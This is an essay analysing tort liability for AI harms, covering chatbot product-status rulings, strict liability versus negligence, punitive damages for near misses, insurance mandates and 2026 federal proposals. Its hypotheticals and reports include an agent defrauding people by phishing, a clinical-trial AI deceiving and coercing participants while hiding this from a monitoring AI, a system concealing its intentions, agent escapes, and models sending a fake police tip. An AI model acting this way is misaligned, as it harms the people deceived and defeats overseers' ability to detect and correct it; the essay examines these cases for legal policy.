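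Weil is right about states that strictly require plaintiffs to show a safer design was possible, but he gives too little weight to the others. In California, where many of the chatbot suits are pending, whether an AI model counts as a product could determine who has to prove what, and treating it as one might allow a claim that negligence law would reject.

### How courts have ruled on product status

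Most rulings so far have decided only whether a case may continue. When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the breakthrough for plaintiffs. A mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the products liability claims. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, she treated the Character.AI app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, but not where the alleged defect was in its ideas or expressions. She also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her ruling.

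The line between design and expression would probably help the phishing victims if they complained that the agent had no monitor, but might hurt them if they complained about what its emails said. Separately, AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage.

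In 2026, a federal judge went further on software in general, predicting that the Texas Supreme Court would treat an electronic health record system as a product and declining to dismiss the claim. Hudson (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, criticises the judge for saying little about the limits on federal judges who expand state law, and notes that the judge drew inferences in favour of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. He also describes an earlier case in which a Texas appeals court assumed software could be a product but still dismissed the case under the economic loss rule, which bars claims for purely financial loss and also threatens the phishing victims' negligence claims.

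Courts have split on whether social media platforms are products. Sharkey contrasts the California state court that thought products must be static things with a federal court in the same state that went through the platforms' features one by one and treated several as products. In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court would not extend products liability to social media. The negligence verdict supports Weil's view that the product label is not always needed.

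The main test for chatbots is now in San Francisco, where the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order brought a group of suits against OpenAI before one court in February 2026. The order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The twelve suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Families were still pursuing the suits on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. In May 2026, Google asked a federal court to dismiss a similar claim over its own chatbot, brought by a father over his son's suicide. Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs do not suit products liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims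 Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families, so a victory for them would only partly help the third parties Weil is concerned about. The First County Bank suit, over the woman killed by her son, is one of the exceptions among the San Francisco cases. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a federal suit over the son's own death. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to a third party is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). His ruling addressed the overlap between the lawsuits, not whether ChatGPT is a product (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

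OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information. The second argument is an added obstacle for third parties, since users' families usually do not face it. The phishing case is stronger on this point because no human criminal stands between the agent and its victims.

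Some third parties avoid the product question. The insurer Nippon Life, which sued OpenAI in March 2026, treats ChatGPT as a service, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. In July, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly made about him (Claims Journal, 2026). The defamation claim does not require Starbuck to show that Bard was a defective product.

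Cases about physical or emotional harm are still a small part of AI litigation. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched a government database for federal opinions that mention artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They found 727 and kept the 559 in which AI was central. They developed categories by reading small batches of cases, had GPT-5 sort the rest, and checked a random 50 by hand, which closely matched GPT-5's sorting. Of the 559 opinions, 217 concerned the use of AI in legal proceedings, such as filings written by a chatbot, and 135 concerned intellectual property. Only 38 fell under "harmful conduct", which covers negligence and other torts along with some criminal cases.

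By contrast, 261 entries in a public database of AI incidents, about a quarter of the total, concerned safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the court opinions. Yu and Hutson infer that the outcome in court depends less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing law recognises. That fits Weil's argument, but it doesn't show that injured people are losing products claims. The study did not record rulings on whether AI systems are products, and it left out state-court cases, such as the San Francisco cases and *K.G.M.* It also missed disputes that ended without a written opinion.

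Sharkey no longer presents products liability as the general answer. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also worry less than many scholars about the opacity of AI systems, because a jury can judge whether a design was defective without knowing how the system reached a decision. This helps victims who can point to a better design but can't explain the model's behaviour.

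### Statutes that make AI a product

Legislatures can decide whether AI is a product without waiting for a test case. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims over them. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) still described it as a Senate proposal in March 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Even if Congress did, the phishing victims would still have to prove that the AI system was defective.

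The European Union has also changed its test for defects. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. K&L Gates notes that the directive also covers companies that substantially modify an AI system. It does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a claimant does not have to produce an alternative design. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the product is likely defective. A company can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced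 enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence.

This defence does not fit the case that most worries Weil, because the developer in that case already knows that its agents sometimes deceive people, even though it has no reliable way to stop them. A European physically injured by such an agent might therefore win, while an American would lose in a state that requires plaintiffs to show a safer design was possible. The phishing victims would have no claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss.

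## How much of the risk the developer ends up paying for

When the phishing victims lose their case, they bear the cost of the fraud, and the developer keeps what it earned from the agent. Weil cares less about compensating them than about how developers will act if they expect to keep winning. Unlike customers, the people who will receive an agent's emails cannot switch supplier or hold out for a lower price, and nobody knows in advance who they are. Weil therefore argues that developers and their customers share the gains while strangers bear much of the harm. Any harm that courts do not make developers pay for remains an externality, and he expects developers to spend too little on preventing it.

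### Being careful and doing less

Negligence law would leave part of this externality in place even if courts applied it well. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that negligence gives people a reason to be careful but no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Suppose a woman always drives carefully, and each extra mile is worth 10 cents to her but imposes 15 cents of expected harm on pedestrians. If she hits someone, she owes nothing because she was careful, so she has no reason to count the 15 cents when she decides how far to drive. Under strict liability she would have to pay for the harm, so she would drive less.

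Shavell's result also implies that strict liability has a drawback, since potential victims have less reason to cut back on activities that expose them to harm if the injurer always pays. That hardly matters for the phishing victims, who could only have protected themselves by giving up email.

For an AI developer, doing less might mean releasing fewer models, releasing them later, or running agents unsupervised for shorter periods. The figures below are hypothetical. Each row adds one step to the row above.

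| Steps the developer takes | Developer's spending | Expected harm to third parties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard safeguards | $5 million | $60 million | $65 million |
| A new safeguard as well | $15 million | $30 million | $45 million |
| A delayed release as well | $30 million | $5 million | $35 million |

Suppose courts require only the standard safeguards as reasonable care, as Weil predicts. The developer spends $5 million on them and stops, because spending another $10 million would prevent $30 million of harm to third parties but save the developer nothing. Third parties bear the remaining $60 million of harm, so the total cost is $65 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for whatever harm remains, so it also spends $10 million to avoid $30 million in damages, and then $15 million to avoid another $25 million.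 The total cost falls to $35 million, made up of $30 million for safeguards and $5 million in damages.

Most of that difference depends on what courts count as a precaution. If a jury would treat the new safeguard and the delay as part of reasonable care, as Ramakrishnan thinks it could, the developer would take all three steps under negligence too. Third parties would then bear only the remaining $5 million. Shavell's point would still matter for a developer that expected to earn $32 million from the release. It would go ahead under negligence, where its costs are $30 million, but cancel the release under strict liability, where they are $35 million.

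A safeguard that hasn't been invented yet is harder for negligence law to deal with, because a jury can't blame a developer for omitting it. Weil argues that only a developer that expects to pay for harm whether or not it was negligent has a reason to look for such a safeguard. He says that van der Merwe and colleagues concede this, but their concession is narrower. They say strict liability gives "especially clear" incentives to exceed what regulators require, but they think negligence can do so too where the industry's own standards are higher. Strict liability wouldn't lead to enough research either. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that competitors can copy a safety technique once it is known, so its inventor collects only part of the benefit.

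These calculations also assume that victims win whenever the law is on their side. Suppose a developer that skips the standard safeguards must pay for all $100 million of harm if the victims prove breach. If they prove it less than 5% of the time, the developer's expected damages are less than the $5 million the safeguards cost, so it will skip even those. If victims can recover only for the $40 million of harm that the safeguards would have prevented, the threshold is 12.5%.

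Such low success rates are plausible for some kinds of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login is stolen may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Strict liability would not help her, because she would still have to connect the theft to the developer.

### Harms too large to pay

Strict liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. On AXRP, Weil called such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction and any disaster that leaves no functioning courts, but smaller disasters can also exceed what a developer can pay. In the Noema essay, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people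 or two million.

Weil would charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers, including a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensatory damages would be $10 million.

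But a system willing to do this might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, which Weil would add to the award as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million.

Current law makes such an award very unlikely. Punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks most plaintiffs in AI cases will be unable to prove. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful about recklessness, and says a developer would invite punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model whose risk it could not reduce. Even then, the size of the award would be a problem, because each participant would receive 200 times her compensatory damages, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above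 nine times would be constitutional.

*TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives Weil some support. The Court let stand an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more than it did. But the potential victim in that case was the plaintiff. Most people at risk from an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the clinical trial lawsuit, and *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Neither can set aside the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

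The jury would also have to estimate the risk, assumed here to be 0.2%. If it chose 0.02% instead, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and no expert could say with much confidence which estimate was right. Weil concedes this is a formidable problem. He replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how one system failed.

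The scheme also depends on how often small failures come before large ones. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 small failures for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. The clinical trial figures have a related weakness. Suppose a system carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe but has only a one in ten chance of first causing an injury that leads to a lawsuit. Its developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the jury multiplied the award by ten. A developer that thought its system would hide its intentions until it could do great damage would expect to pay almost nothing.

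Ramakrishnan argues instead that the prospect of bankruptcy can give a developer worse incentives under strict liability than under negligence. If any catastrophe would ruin a company, it gains nothing under strict liability by making the catastrophe smaller, but under negligence it may survive if it can show that it was careful.

His example of safety programmes for a possible $200 billion catastrophe both supports this argument and shows its limits. The developer has only $5 billion. Under strict liability, the basic programme costs it $10 million plus a 1% chance of losing everything, for an expected total of $60 million. The advanced programme costs $50 million plus a 0.5% chance, for an expected total of $75 million, so the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, the advanced programme costs only $50 million if a jury would accept it as reasonable care, so the developer has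 a reason to choose it. But Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million. If courts insisted on that, the developer would be better off choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence works better than strict liability only if courts require less care than the formula does.

### What Weil would change

Weil most wants courts to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to frontier AI. Under the Restatement (Third), such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil thinks frontier AI easily meets the second condition because so few organisations can afford the computing power. He says the first will be controversial. He believes the evidence supports it, but concedes that strict liability is "not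 the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine".

The second condition may be harder to meet than Weil suggests. Under a comment in the Restatement, supplying electricity is in common usage even if only one company does it, because the wires reach nearly every home. A developer could make the same argument about a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will spread as more companies build powerful models, and that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to those who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The courts' refusal would be a smaller obstacle in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was running the model itself.

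Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could say which capabilities count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but the skill at reading code that it would use also helps engineers find and fix flaws. He thinks courts would end up comparing risks with justifications, which negligence law already does more openly.

Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, avoids the question of abnormal danger. A victim would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human did it. She would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that fine-tuned or scaffolded the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, no matter how careful it had been.

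Many torts depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and people disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. Under the bill, if a court would infer a state of mind from a human's behaviour, it should presume the same of an AI system that behaves similarly, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. This would help the phishing victims, because a fraud claim would also avoid negligence law's restrictions on purely financial loss. But if the user should have foreseen the fraud, the bill would not make the developer liable, and the victims might be left suing someone with no money.

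SB 358 was only a bill when Weil defended it in June 2025, and in October 2026 he was still describing the gap it was meant to close.

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough capital instead, would not be allowed to deploy. This is partly a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who worry that under a liability system the companies most eager to deploy will be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer would assess the risk independently and charge for it from the first day. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and may be unable to insure these risks because nobody knows how large they are.

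A cap on liability would defeat much of Weil's purpose. He rejects the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability, because it leaves the public with the risk of the worst accidents.

### What strict liability might discourage

AI also benefits people who never pay for it, such as a patient whose doctor uses a chatbot to reach the right diagnosis. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes, but cannot collect all the benefit, may hold back a product worth having. Suppose that delaying the release in the illustrative example would also cost the public $20 million in lost benefits. The delay would then cost $35 million in total and prevent only $25 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would still delay, because the delay would cost it only $15 million.

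Weil answers that governments should reward outside benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, rather than by excusing developers from paying for the harm they do. Shavell takes a similar view. But the subsidy has to depend on the decision it is meant to change. The developer in the example gains $10 million by delaying, so it would release on time if it were paid more than $10 million to do so, but not if it were given a general research grant. Ramakrishnan makes this point about much smaller decisions, such as whether a model should tell a user the safe dose of a common medicine; legislatures are unlikely to subsidise each of these answers.

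This is a good reason not to make developers pay for every misuse of ordinary information, and Weil is also cautious about misuse. It is a weaker reason to exempt the developer of the phishing agent from liability, since nobody benefits when an agent commits fraud. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drafted rule of strict liability for egregious malfunctions would largely avoid his objection, though he would rather deal with such malfunctions through negligence law.

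Ramakrishnan's other main concern is that liability may discourage developers from learning about their own models. Axios presents liability as a reason to identify risks and test for them before release. Ramakrishnan replies that testing may create the document that proves a plaintiff's case, and that evidence a company knew of a risk can also expose it to punitive damages. In 2024, he and his co-authors suggested that replacing negligence with strict liability for certain risks might help, presumably because a developer that is liable even if it was careful has less to lose by recording what it knew.

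By 2026 he thought this would solve only part of the problem at best. Plaintiffs would still need evidence that the model caused the injury, and that evidence would help them even more under strict liability. A developer might therefore publish a model's weights instead of offering access through its own servers, since publishing them leaves it with no record of who used the model for what. Under negligence, it would at least risk being found careless for publishing the weights.

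Weil would have to reply that a developer facing large damages wants to find dangers before they injure anyone. That is true of dangers the developer can fix cheaply, but it may prefer not to know about the others. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but he doubts that any liability rule is enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI. He now wants the government or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt, because dangerous capabilities have begun to appear.

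### Insurance costs and state patchworks

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make people pay twice for the same insurance. People injured by AI systems often already have health insurance. If the developer is liable, its insurer covers the same injury, and the developer passes on the premiums through higher prices. Geistfeld argues that even if strict liability makes AI safer, the people it is supposed to protect could be worse off, because the extra insurance may cost them more than the added safety is worth.

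How much this matters depends on how far liability reduces accidents. In the illustrative example, strict liability lowers the total cost by $30 million and leaves only $5 million of harm to insure, so the duplicated cover would have to be extraordinarily expensive to cancel the gain. Geistfeld's objection would be much stronger if developers could do little to prevent the harm, because they would then pay for many injuries without preventing them. The objection also applies best to medical bills, because health insurance does not repay the phishing victims, and Weil's proposal for near misses is meant for disasters that no ordinary policy could cover.

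Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, objected in 2025 that different liability rules in each state would burden AI companies, especially small ones, and that judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently. He supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Weil replied that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem "entirely", because it sets no requirements that could differ from state to state and gives companies the same reason everywhere to make their systems safe.

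That is mostly right about design, because a developer would not need 50 versions of its model, as it might if each state required a different safeguard. But states could still disagree about which harms count, how much to award and whether to allow punitive damages for near misses, so the cost of the same failure would depend on where the victims lived. Weil accepts there is a case for a federal liability rule. He also acknowledges that developers might move abroad to avoid strict rules, that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign company with few American assets, and that liability has little effect on governments, which are often immune from suit.

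### The federal proposals of 2026

In August 2026, after that summer's agent escapes, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that the law had no clear answer. The next month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reported that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability law works better than new rules.

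Their argument assumes that existing law can hold the creators liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. In Stanciuc's report, Weil says that when an agent does what would be criminal for a person, there may be nobody the law can hold liable. He is right about cases where every company took reasonable care, but a developer that ran a careless test could still be liable for negligence.

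On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The warning did not give injured people a new legal claim. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties calling for Congress to go further, with civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

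The two specific proposals Stanciuc describes would affect Weil's gap very differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The bill could settle whether a developer owes a duty to a company its model breaks into, but the company would still have to show that the limits were unreasonable. A developer that had used every known safeguard would probably win, just as Weil expects it to under negligence law. The other proposal, the AI LEAD Act, has a similar weakness because it would still require proof of a defect.

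A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would address Weil's central complaint by holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. In the illustrative example, that change would lead the developer to take all three steps. But a developer can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns, so strict liability alone would leave the largest risks with the public. In his Just Security essay of 30 October, Weil was still calling for changes that would make companies responsible for catastrophic risks as well as for what their systems do.
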